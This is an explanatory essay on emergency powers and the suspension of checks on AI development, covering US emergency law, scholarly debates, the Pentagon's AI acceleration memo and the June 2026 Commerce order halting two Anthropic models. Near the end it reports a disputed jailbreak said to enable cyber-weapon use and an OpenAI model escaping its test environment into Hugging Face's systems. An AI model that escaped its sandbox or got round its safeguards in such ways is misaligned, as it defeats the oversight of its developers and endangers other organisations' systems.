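# Emergency powers and the suspension of checks on AI development

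## Checks on AI and the ways an emergency suspends them

Emergency powers are legal powers that a government may use in a crisis, such as a war or an epidemic, but lacks or can use only with difficulty in ordinary times. They exist because crises arrive without warning and legislatures are slow. Using them usually means setting aside a requirement, such as a permit, a hearing, a vote on spending or a duty to publish. In AI policy, emergency powers can set aside checks, meaning any rule, test, review, disclosure duty, lawsuit or vote that can stop, slow or expose what an AI developer or a government does with AI. Suspending a check means setting it aside for the length of a crisis, by law, waiver, secrecy or haste.

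In a crisis, which checks on AI can be suspended, who can suspend them, for how long, and do they come back? The answers matter whether a government uses emergency powers to rush AI into service or to shut down a dangerous system.

### The checks in late 2026

About half of the checks on the most capable models rest on promises, and the rest on law.

| Check | What it rests on | State in early December 2026 |
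|---|---|---|
| Company release gates (tests a model must pass before use or release) | The company's own policy | In use; the company can rewrite them |
| Outside evaluators | Agreements with developers | In use, on terms the developer accepts |
| Federal vetting before release | Executive order of June 2026 | Voluntary |
| White House Accord | Pledge by six companies | Signed; first deadlines on 31 December |
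| California's SB 53 | State statute | Took effect on 1 January 2026 |
| EU AI Act | EU regulation | Partly in force; duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025 |
| Courts | Constitutions and statutes | Open to anyone with standing to sue |
| Legislatures | Constitutions | Able to legislate, investigate and withhold money |

The newest check is the Accord, which President Trump signed in September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Under the timetable in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire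 an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls by 31 December, and have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027. The commitment to board review is weaker. The companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by the same January date, in the White House wording that Reuters reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The pledges remain voluntary, though the White House is weighing whether to make them binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

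Federal vetting is voluntary too. The June order lets the government examine the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before release, but only if the developer agrees. Newsday (2026) noted that Trump had postponed a signing ceremony less than two weeks earlier because he worried that a similar policy could weaken the country's technological lead. That concern would presumably carry more weight in wartime.

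A promise can be undone without emergency law, because a company can stop keeping it or the White House can stop asking for it. Emergency law matters mainly for the checks in the lower half of the table, which rest on a statute or a constitution. SB 53, for instance, requires large developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) to publish a safety framework and report serious safety incidents to the state. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order aimed at differences among state laws, which the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) said create a costly compliance regime. But an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. For the statute to lose its force, the state must repeal it, Congress must pass a law that overrides it, or a court must rule against it.

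### Five ways to suspend a check, and immunity from suit

The most visible way to suspend a check is an order under emergency law. An executive declares an emergency and then uses a power that the legislature granted in advance. In 2019 Trump declared an emergency at the southern border and moved military construction money to a wall that Congress had declined to fund, bypassing the legislature's vote on spending. *Reforming Emergency Powers to Uphold the Balances and Limitations* (2024), by the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, reviews the case.

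A waiver excuses people from following a rule without repealing it. The COVID-19 emergency allowed the health secretary to waive certain requirements for health programs under the Social Security Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025).

A standing exemption does not depend on a crisis, because the legislature writes it into the law from the start. The EU's AI Act, for example, exempts AI systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes.

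Secrecy leaves the rules in force but hides conduct that might break them. In May 2026, the Department of War announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Outside researchers and the press cannot observe what those systems do there.

Haste also weakens the legislature's own scrutiny. Congress received and passed the Emergency Banking Act on 9 March 1933, before most House members had seen the text.

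Immunity from lawsuits belongs with these five, but it matters later, after a product has hurt someone. A lawsuit may then be the only check left, and immunity removes it. Under the PREP Act, a 2005 US law, the health secretary can issue a declaration that protects makers of vaccines and other countermeasures from most claims.

Some of these methods are easier to contest than others. An order or a waiver usually has a date and a signature, so an opponent knows what to challenge and when it should lapse. A standing exemption has no natural end, since no crisis began it. Secrecy makes a challenge harder still, because opponents must first learn that there is something to challenge. Once the president signs a hurried law, it stays in force like any other law until the legislature repeals it, unless it contains a sunset clause, which ends it on a set date.

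### The inquiry behind the National Emergencies Act

The main US statute on emergency orders came out of a Senate committee's discovery that four national emergencies were in force at once. The Senate had set up the committee in 1972 to study what would happen if the country ended the only national emergency it knew of, which President Truman had declared in 1950 during the Korean War. The committee found three others: President Roosevelt's banking emergency of March 1933 and two that President Nixon had declared, over a postal strike in 1970 and over currency and foreign trade in 1971. In 1973 it reported that the four proclamations kept 470 provisions of federal law in effect.

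The senators put much of the blame on Congress, which had habitually granted emergency authority without an end date, according to another U.S. Senate report from the inquiry. The final report of the Senate Special Committee on National Emergencies and Delegated Emergency Powers (1976) observed that a majority of living Americans had spent their whole lives under emergency rule. Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in August 1976, and President Ford signed it in September. The act set a procedure for declaring new emergencies and, after a two-year delay, ended the powers from the old declarations.

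### How a declaration works

The Act grants no emergency power itself. In *Restoring Congressional Oversight Over Emergency Powers* (2024), a hearing published by the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, Satya Thallam, a former Senate aide who had worked on an earlier reform bill, described the Act as a key to a vault. The vault holds other statutes, each of which lets the president take a particular action during a national emergency.

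To declare an emergency, the president issues a proclamation, sends it to Congress immediately and publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of official notices. The Act does not define an emergency, so the president initially decides what counts as one. Under the rules in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title, the president must also name the statutes he means to use, either in the declaration or in a later published order. He may not exercise any of the powers until he does.

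In the latest count, Elizabeth Goitein, who studies emergency powers at the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, found that an emergency declaration unlocks 137 statutory provisions (*The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, 2025). Michigan Public (2025) gave the Brennan Center's list as 150, probably because it included 13 further powers that become available only if Congress itself declares the emergency. Staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure described those 13 powers in *Never-Ending Emergencies* (2023).

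Some of the provisions are mundane, but others let presidents freeze Americans' assets without going to a judge, control domestic transport, and take over or close communications facilities. Goitein told senators in 2024 that the power over communications could arguably extend to internet traffic in the United States. That traffic includes most people's use of AI models. According to the Brennan Center, nearly 70 percent of the powers have never been invoked. But presidents constantly use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that lets them block transactions in response to threats that arise wholly or largely abroad. Of the 43 emergencies in effect in 2024, 40 concerned IEEPA sanctions.

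An emergency lapses on its anniversary unless the president publishes a notice of renewal and sends it to Congress within the preceding ninety days. This requirement is easy to meet. Lawfare reported that in January 2026 Trump extended his energy emergency for another year without adding any explanation. Presidents have kept an emergency from 1979 going the same way.

Under the Act, as printed in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives*, each chamber of Congress "shall meet to consider a vote" on terminating an emergency every six months. In practice, Congress has treated this as optional, and the Act has no penalty for skipping the review. A Senate committee reviewed the Iran emergency twice in 1980. The Congressional Research Service found no public record of Congress or its committees discussing a termination between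 those reviews and the 2005–2006 session.

### Why ending an emergency takes two-thirds of Congress

The president can end an emergency by proclamation, and Congress can end one by joint resolution. The Act puts the resolution on a fast track, giving the committee fifteen calendar days to report it and the full chamber three more to vote. The other chamber then follows the same schedule.

Under the National Emergencies Act as passed in 1976, Congress needed only a concurrent resolution to end an emergency. Such a resolution passes both houses by simple majority and does not go to the president. This was a legislative veto, which let Congress cancel what it had allowed the executive to do. The Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto in 1983 in *INS v. Chadha*, a deportation case, holding that Congress can make law only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the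 president. In 1985 Congress therefore replaced the concurrent resolution with a joint resolution, which the president may sign or veto.

The president who declared an emergency can now veto Congress's attempt to end it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if every member votes. Senator Charles Mathias, who had co-chaired the original inquiry and sponsored the 1985 change, thought little would be lost, because a president at odds with a majority of Congress would mean an impasse under either kind of resolution. His view is hard to reconcile with the 1976 text, under which the majority would have won. But after *Chadha*, Congress could no longer use the old mechanism anyway, and Mathias pointed out that it could still refuse to fund the president's measures.

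Congress has rarely ended an emergency. By February 2025, members had introduced 16 termination resolutions, and one had become law. In 2019 both houses voted to end the border emergency, but Trump vetoed the resolution and work on the wall continued. Congress succeeded in ending the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023 because President Biden agreed to sign the resolution.

A successful vote ends the powers, but under the Act it does not undo what officials have already done with them or cancel penalties already incurred. If a company had trained or released a model while a check was suspended, the model would still exist after the vote.

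The Senate committee's 2024 bill would have reversed the default by ending an emergency after 30 days unless Congress approved it. The bill exempted emergencies declared to impose IEEPA sanctions, which make up most emergencies. It lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

### What a declaration cannot do

Many constitutions provide for a state of emergency, and some let the head of state suspend rights while it lasts. India's allows the president to suspend court enforcement of most fundamental rights, though the proclamation expires within a month unless both houses of parliament approve it by a special majority. The US system gives the president less power at the start of an emergency but makes it harder for the legislature to end one. In *National Emergency Powers*, the Congressional Research Service identified habeas corpus, the right to have a court review one's detention, as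 the only constitutional protection that the text allows anyone to suspend. Any other powers a president gains by declaring an emergency come from statutes, and courts can review how he uses them.

A declaration therefore would not by itself void SB 53 or stop a lawsuit against an AI developer. The president would need one of the 137 provisions to authorize that. Presidents have read such provisions broadly, and courts have sometimes ruled against them. The Supreme Court blocked Biden's cancellation of student debt in 2023, and in 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, it rejected tariffs that Trump had imposed under IEEPA. A writer at Notice & Comment has since proposed that judges presume a broad emergency statute adds no new power where a more specific statute would ordinarily govern the action. That presumption would favor any specific law Congress had already passed on AI.

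Goitein worries that a president may claim emergency powers without finding a provision that grants them. In 2025 Trump said he would declare a national emergency to keep control of the police in Washington, D.C., beyond a 30-day legal limit, although none of the 137 provisions gives him any authority over that force. A court can reject such a claim, but that may take months, and in the meantime officials and companies have to decide whether to obey.

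### Powers that need no declaration

Several of the powers that governments use on AI companies fall outside the National Emergencies Act of 1976. The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense, does not require a declared emergency. Neither do export controls, which the Commerce Department can impose on a single company by letter. The Insurrection Act, which allows the president to deploy troops at home, also requires no declaration under the 1976 Act, though Goitein counts it as an emergency power for practical reasons. Public health emergencies and natural disasters are declared under separate statutes. The 1976 Act's annual expiry and fast-track vote do not apply to any of these powers.

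## Is emergency government a danger or a necessity?

A president can keep an emergency going for decades. Whether that is dangerous depends on what governments do with the powers once the crisis has passed. On the ratchet view, government powers grow in a crisis and do not return to their earlier level. On the discretion view, executives should act fast in a crisis, and courts and legislatures should largely defer to them. Both views developed from debates about war, economic depression and terrorism.

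### Higgs's ratchet

The economic historian Robert Higgs set out the best-known version of the ratchet view in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). According to the Independent Institute's page on the book, Higgs argues that a series of national crises wore down the traditional barriers to government growth in the United States, and that their legacies long outlived them. In a passage that Lanke (2014) quotes in a blog review, Higgs divides each episode into five stages: precrisis normality, expansion, maturity, retrenchment and postcrisis normality. Government grows at its usual pace before the crisis, jumps in size during expansion, and stays large while the crisis lasts. It then shrinks by less than it grew, so its usual growth resumes from a higher starting point.

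Suppose an index of government size starts at 100 and grows 2 percent a year, reaching about 110 after five years of peace. If a war instead raises it to 200 and later cuts bring it down to 130 by the fifth year, most of the wartime growth is gone, and people living at the time may think government has returned to normal. But it is about 18 percent larger than it would have been without the war, and it will stay 18 percent larger if it keeps growing at 2 percent a year. Higgs's argument depends on growth continuing at that rate. If growth slowed after the war, government would eventually be the size it would have been without the war.

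Higgs cared more about the scope of government's authority over economic decisions than about its spending. Hiring more soldiers for a war makes a government bigger, while drafting them also gives it a new power. He thought governments use drafts, price controls and priority claims on raw materials partly because these hide the cost. Paying every soldier a market wage would require taxes that voters can see, whereas conscription leaves the conscripts to bear much of the cost, and few people add it up. Voters in a crisis also want quick action and have little patience for debate, which frees officials to follow their own preferences.

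Retrenchment stays incomplete partly because the agencies created in a crisis acquire staff and clients who fight to keep them open. Higgs accepted this but thought it explained too little, because crises also changed how courts read the Constitution and what Congress was willing to enact. He put more weight on beliefs. While controls were in force, officials got better at running them, which made them less burdensome. Opponents had predicted tyranny, but elections took place on schedule and people worshipped as before, so the warnings came to seem exaggerated. Some people also benefited from the controls. Measures that the public had accepted as a temporary evil became tolerable, so people were already more accepting of controls when the next crisis began. Higgs acknowledged that a backlash might outweigh these effects and left that question to historical research.

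The mechanism he described applies fairly directly to AI, though he was not writing about it. If developers skipped their release tests during a year-long emergency and nothing visibly went wrong, officials would find it harder to argue afterwards that the tests had been necessary. An agency that took control of AI training in a crisis would also be hard to close for the older reasons, since it would have staff, favored contractors and a near-monopoly on the expertise needed to judge whether the danger had passed.

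### Emergency statutes without working limits

Elizabeth Goitein argues that American emergency statutes contain few effective limits, and that abuse was rare for decades largely because presidents restrained themselves. She found that before 2019, presidents had declared only five emergencies under the National Emergencies Act for purposes other than economic sanctions, all after sudden events such as the September 11 attacks and Hurricane Katrina. By contrast, Trump declared a border emergency in 2019 when unlawful crossings were near a 40-year low, and said that he "didn't need to do this" but wanted to build the wall faster. In his second term he declared nine emergencies in eight months, compared with Biden's 11 in four years.

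When presidents don't restrain themselves, Congress and the courts have to limit their use of emergency powers. In theory, any member of Congress can force a vote on ending an emergency, but the House can change its rules to prevent one. When Goitein wrote in autumn 2025, House leaders had blocked every such attempt against Trump's second-term declarations. Courts have long been reluctant to ask whether an emergency exists, and several have held or suggested that they cannot review a president's decision to declare one. In some cases under the Alien Enemies Act, a 1798 law on wartime deportation, judges concluded that they could interpret the statute but had to accept the president's account of the facts.

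Weitzman (2021) traces much of the trouble to the loss of Congress's simple-majority vote after *Chadha*. He thinks the change gutted the statute to serve a formal theory of the Constitution. The complaint comes from more than one side of politics. The libertarian Cato Institute writes of the "normalization of emergency rule" in much the same terms as Goitein's more liberal Brennan Center.

Still, "few limits that work" describes how emergencies begin and how long they last better than it describes what presidents can do with them. Judges who won't review whether an emergency exists will still decide what a statute allows, as the Supreme Court did when it ruled against Trump's tariffs in 2026. In October 2025 a federal judge in Oregon, whom Trump had appointed, went further and examined the facts. She blocked the deployment of National Guard troops to Portland, while accepting that she owed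 the president a great deal of deference.

### The case for discretion

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, in *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003), defended the courts for holding back. They favor the accommodation view, on which courts relax constitutional rules in an emergency so that power can move to the executive, which can act quickly and decisively. On the alternative, the strict enforcement view, the rules stay the same, although the government may win more cases because its interests weigh more. Posner and Vermeule accept that accommodation lets the executive violate some rights, but argue that this is tolerable when the stakes are high enough.

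In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), excerpted in Opinio Juris' *Online Symposium* (2007), the two professors argue that judges should uphold an emergency measure if the government has any rational basis for it. They start from a frontier between security and liberty, along which more of one means less of the other. A well-functioning government is already on the frontier when a crisis comes, and moves along it as the danger rises and falls. A judge can improve on the government's choice only if the government tends to choose badly and the judge, who has less information and expertise, tends to choose better. The professors doubt that both conditions are met very often.

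The second condition is more demanding than it may sound. Suppose a government adopts 100 emergency measures, 70 good and 30 bad, and a judge can tell which are which 60 percent of the time. The judge will strike down 18 of the bad measures, but also 28 of the good ones. Review is then worthwhile only if the harm from the average bad measure is more than one and a half times the benefit from the average good one. These numbers are invented, but they show why the fact that governments sometimes make terrible mistakes is not by itself an argument for judicial review.

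A weakness in Posner and Vermeule's argument for judicial deference is that some emergency measures do far more harm than others do good. Goitein's examples include the internment of more than 100,000 Japanese Americans during World War II, and torture and warrantless wiretapping after September 11, all of which followed real attacks. Benjamin Davis, a reader of the Opinio Juris excerpts, asked whether he should tell the next person the government tortures that judges could not have improved matters. In 1944, the Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of Japanese Americans from the West Coast, which fits the claim that judges cannot escape the fears of their time. But the ruling is also an example of the deference that Posner and Vermeule recommend, and few people now defend it.

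Critics often say that governments panic in emergencies. Posner and Vermeule answer that fear can also push people to deal with a danger they had been ignoring, and that nobody, including judges, can be shielded from panic without unacceptable drawbacks. Vermeule (2008) compares real legislatures with a rational one, which revises its view of the risk as evidence comes in and delegates power to match. A rational legislature would also grant new powers after an attack if the attack showed that the danger was greater than it had thought, so a surge of new powers is weak evidence of panic. Critics also object that majorities protect themselves by restricting the liberty of minorities. Posner and Vermeule reply that a self-interested majority might just as easily demand too much liberty as too much security. That is possible in principle, but it is hard to see how it applies to the internment.

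### Does the ratchet have a mechanism?

They object mainly that the ratchet theory cannot explain why powers rise in a crisis and then remain. The theory also seems to assume that people agree to temporary measures without noticing that they will be permanent. They think long-term changes in technology and population better explain the growth of executive power, and they point out that individual rights have expanded over the same period. Economists had a similar objection to Higgs, who complained in History News Network's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect* (2008) that his colleagues treated emergencies as outliers around a trend with deeper causes.

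The charge applies more to some versions of the ratchet theory than to others. Higgs did propose mechanisms, entrenched agencies and changed beliefs, and his account doesn't require citizens to be foolish, because governments hide the costs from them. But he was explaining economic controls, and legal protections such as the right to a hearing may not erode in the same way. Goitein and Weitzman describe a mechanism closer to constitutional law. One person can start an emergency, but two-thirds of each chamber may be needed to stop it, so emergencies are easier to start than to end. This proves less than it seems to, though, because a sanctions emergency can last for decades without suspending any domestic check.

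Posner and Vermeule narrowed the disagreement further in *Emergencies and Political Change* (2004), a reply to the scholar Mark Tushnet, who had warned that politicians exploit crises to get what they already wanted. They argued that crises can also break up an unjust status quo, and credited the Civil War with the emancipation of the slaves, the Depression with social security and labor regulation, and World War I with the income tax. Nearly all of these changes outlived the emergency, and the later ones are the kind of government growth Higgs had in mind. So both sides agree that crises can cause permanent changes, but they disagree about whether the changes are bad and whether civil liberties follow the same pattern as taxes and agencies.

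Elena Chachko and Katerina Linos have since made a more cautious case in "Emergency Powers for Good", conceding that executives have often used emergencies to get around the democratic process. Schmidt and Kimbrell object in *Unlawful Actions for Good* that the proposal amounts to letting presidents abuse emergency powers unlawfully so long as the cause is good. This objection matters for AI because almost everyone who wants emergency action has a good cause in mind, whether winning a war or stopping a dangerous system.

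### Ackerman's escalator

Bruce Ackerman, a constitutional scholar, would let the executive act quickly in an emergency, but its added powers would expire unless a larger majority of legislators voted for each extension. Ackerman's *The Emergency Constitution* (2004) draws partly on the Roman Republic, whose consuls could appoint a dictator for up to six months but could not appoint themselves. Rome named about ninety dictators in three hundred years, and none stayed past the limit.

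In his version, the executive may act alone for one week if the legislature is sitting and for at most two weeks if it is not. A simple majority can then extend the emergency for two or three months. Extending it for another two months takes a 60 percent vote, the two months after that take 70 percent, and every later extension takes 80 percent. The table applies these rules to both chambers of Congress for an emergency that begins on 1 February, assuming that Congress is in session, every member votes and the first extension lasts two months.

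| Period | Support required | House votes | Senate votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 February | President alone | None | None |
| 8 February to 8 April | Majority | 218 | 51 |
| 8 April to 8 June | 60 percent | 261 | 60 |
| 8 June to 8 August | 70 percent | 305 | 70 |
| From 8 August, renewed every two months | 80 percent | 348 | 80 |

By August, 21 senators could end the emergency by voting no, whereas under present law 34 senators can keep one in force by upholding the president's veto.

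Ackerman expects the rising threshold to change behavior well before August. A president who will soon need opposition votes has a reason to use emergency powers sparingly. Legislators who fear looking weak can vote for the emergency at first, when their votes make no difference, and oppose it later without losing their reputation for toughness. He also wants the opposition to hold most of the seats on the oversight committees, with immediate access to all documents, because the executive would otherwise be tempted to win votes by hiding its mistakes. As evidence that enough dissenters exist, he cites a scorecard for the Congress that passed the Patriot Act, on which 115 representatives sided with the American Civil Liberties Union on at least 80 percent of the issues. Only 88 would be needed to block an extension at the last step, although representatives with good scores might still not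 vote to end an emergency while the public is frightened.

In *Self-Defeating Proposals*, Vermeule (2006) objected that Ackerman's account of the problem rules out his own solution. If politicians exploit emergencies and go along with executives who exploit them, it is hard to see why they would adopt a scheme that prevents this. The objection is serious, but it does not show that the escalator would work badly if a country had it. And in calm periods, legislators do sometimes bind their successors, as Congress tried to do in 1976.

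Another difficulty is that an AI emergency may last longer than Ackerman's scheme allows. He designed it for occasional terrorist attacks, after which the danger and the need for reassurance fade, and he doubted that any legal structure would survive attacks that never stopped. An emergency over one malfunctioning AI system might fit the scheme well, since it could be over within the president's first week of emergency power. But a military race in AI might last for years, and the 80 percent rule would end the emergency whether or not the race had ended. Even one week could have lasting effects if the president uses it to set aside safety tests, because a model released in that week is hard to take back.

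### The Pentagon's wartime approach to AI

The discretion view has already reached AI policy, without a declaration of emergency. In the Department of War's (2026) AI strategy memorandum of 9 January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth described military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and told his staff to approach risk tradeoffs "as if we were at war". He also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. His list of "blockers" includes test and evaluation, certification, and authorizations to operate, which are the security approvals a system needs before it can run on a military network.

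The board's reach therefore depends on how much of the military's AI testing is governed by internal policy. In a speech the same month, Hegseth said that the department now treats barriers in test and evaluation, among other areas, as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

Hegseth wrote in the memorandum that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." In AI safety, alignment means that a system pursues the aims its developers intended. If he meant that, he was accepting some risk from misaligned AI in return for speed. But he did not define the word, and in a document about bureaucratic obstacles it could also mean agreement among offices. Either way, he decided in advance that delay was the greater risk, which tests would normally help to determine case by case.

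Several of Hegseth's orders put the principle into practice. The department must deploy the newest models within 30 days of their public release, and he made this a primary criterion for choosing suppliers. Officials must report monthly on deployment speed for the main projects, but the unclassified text does not require them to report the number of accidents or failed tests. Contracts for AI services must allow "any lawful use", a term that soon led to a dispute over one developer's safety limits.

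There is a reasonable argument for letting commanders waive AI evaluations. Models improve so quickly that a year-long evaluation may approve a system that is already obsolete, and soldiers whose enemy has better AI may die because of the delay. Posner and Vermeule's theory supports giving the executive room to make that judgment because the executive knows more than anyone who might second-guess it. But some of that knowledge comes from testing, so a commander who waives an evaluation loses some of the knowledge that justified the deference.

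The retrenchment stage that Higgs described is absent here. Hegseth set no end date for the board and expected the race to last "for the foreseeable future". Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) noted that this was the Pentagon's third such strategy in four years, so the urgency is hardly new. Suppliers that organize around 30-day updates will have reason to oppose the return of slower tests, and so will officials whose superiors judge them on speed. But a later secretary could restore the old requirements with another memorandum, which is much easier than winning two-thirds of each chamber of Congress. The law would not prevent the tests from coming back, so if they did not, the reason would be interests and beliefs, as Higgs thought.

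### Where the views divide

People who hold these views weigh liberty and security differently, but much of their quarrel is over facts. They disagree about how far the powers reach, which for AI includes which checks a president or a department can set aside without Congress, and whether a court would step in before a model was in use. They also disagree about how much harm haste and secrecy do. The discretion view depends on that harm being smaller than the harm from delay, so it is weakened if rushed decisions regularly cause harm that an ordinary review would have caught. Finally, they disagree about whether checks return once the crisis is over. If most do, a suspension is a one-time sacrifice, but if most do not, anyone who suspends a check in a crisis is also deciding how AI will be governed in ordinary times.

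## The case for emergency powers as a brake on dangerous AI

Some people argue that the government needs emergency powers to halt a dangerous AI system, mostly because its ordinary processes may be too slow. Hegseth treated the urgency of an arms race as a reason to put AI models into service faster, but they see urgency as also a reason to be able to stop one. A model's dangerous abilities may come to light within days of its release, or while its developer is still testing it. A federal agency may take years to finish a rule because it normally has to publish a draft and answer public comments, and Congress is often slower. If nobody in government can order a halt in the meantime, the decision rests with the developer, which stands to lose money and perhaps its lead by stopping.

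Using emergency powers to stop dangerous AI also suspends checks, because it sets aside the notice, hearing and public comment that normally protect a company from the government. Supporters therefore still have to explain why officials can be trusted to act before giving reasons.

At first, supporters could look for such a power only in older laws. In 2024 the Institute for Law and AI, a research group, surveyed the existing federal authorities that might apply to frontier models, including export controls. Congress had not written those laws for recalling AI models, and it was unclear how well any of them would work.

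### Amodei's call for a power to block models

In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a new law. He wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI could go from "an amusing toy" to the equivalent of a country of geniuses in the several years Congress can take to act. He had previously asked for little more than disclosure laws such as SB 53, because he thought that rules written before the risks were clear would probably miss them. He changed his mind mainly because of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview. According to the company's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of its proposals, the model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser.

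Amodei bases his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft before they carry passengers. Qualified outsiders would test the most capable AI models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release if the tests showed an unacceptable danger. Amodei would limit this power to those four risks, and he wants safeguards against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

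Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) lists some possible safeguards. The agency might have to sue for a remedy instead of imposing one itself. It might be allowed to act only after a specific failure, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant danger, and not on its own estimate of a model's risk. It would also have to hold equally capable models to the same standard. In an imminent catastrophe the agency could act first, but its order would be reversed after a set period unless a court upheld it.

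Only that last option is an emergency power. The rest is ordinary licensing, and the better it works, the less often anyone should need emergency powers. But testers find only what they think to look for, so even a good licensing system would miss some dangers until after release.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to lock in its own dominance. The proposal exempts small firms, covering only developers with more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or more than $1 billion in annual research spending. But a company just above either threshold would have much the same duties as Anthropic and less money to pay for them. This is a reason to examine the proposal's details, but it has little bearing on whether the government needs the power to block dangerous AI.

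### The order of 12 June

On 12 June, two days after Amodei published his essay, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic by letter to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including the company's own employees. Because Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*), it disabled both models for everyone within hours. Its other models stayed available. Ten days before the directive, Trump had signed the order on voluntary federal vetting.

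Commerce did not publish the letter or its legal basis. It was most likely an is-informed letter, which immediately imposes an export license requirement on one company without public rulemaking. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* traces the authority to the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets Commerce privately inform a company that it needs a license for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China, often before issuing a broader public rule. But it had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

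The dispute was over a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the government's side. He said a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable 5 that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and the export order was a reluctant last resort.

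Anthropic described a much smaller problem. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said the demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. It also said that before the launch, internal and external testers, including the US government, had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that defeats them across the board. Anthropic's statement does not mention the request that Sacks described.

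The two accounts are at least partly compatible, because a technique can produce trivial results in a demonstration and still worry officials about what else it might make possible. But outsiders could not judge whether the worry was reasonable, because the government published neither the letter nor its evidence.

The halt also created security risks. Allied governments had been using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems, and they lost access along with everyone else. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, who wrote that a nation dependent on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight". Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, called the order "baffling" because the same administration had been willing to loosen controls on selling advanced chips to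 China.

The Miami Herald reported that by 18 June the White House and Anthropic were drafting a joint framework for assessing risks. The government allowed limited access from 26 June and lifted the order on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it. The emergency power did work as a fast brake, since one letter took two of the world's most capable models offline in an evening, but it is much less clear whether the halt prevented any harm. Anthropic objected to officials using the power without a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", not to the government having it.

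### Is using a model remotely an export?

Export controls apply to exports, but Anthropic had not shipped Fable 5 anywhere. Its customers send text to the company's servers and receive text back. Rozenshtein thought the order had a plausible legal framework, but its plausibility depends on what Commerce claimed to control.

The model's weights are the clearest case because they are the technology itself, the billions of numbers that let anyone with enough computing power run a copy. The weights stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model, so a control on them would not affect ordinary users. But it would apply to the company's foreign staff, because the rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. That could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw.

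Commerce might instead claim authority over what the model writes. The export rules define technology to include information necessary for developing or using controlled items, which include some tools for cyberattacks. An answer that helped someone build such a tool would arguably count as technology, which supports a control on dangerous answers. To justify a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not block those answers, and the two sides disagreed on that point.

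The broadest claim is that any foreign use of a running model is an export. The Commerce Department has not traditionally treated foreign customers' use of software on American servers that way. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote access, and Rozenshtein took this as a sign that existing law does not clearly cover it. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass a bill just to remove doubt about existing law.

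A court could settle the question if a company sued. But a company under such an order has a strong reason to negotiate instead, because it would go without its best product for as long as the case lasted.

### An escape in July and a bill the same week

In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and reached systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the incident first, and OpenAI gave its account five days later. An order about foreign customers would have been little help, because the danger came from a model that the developer was still testing.

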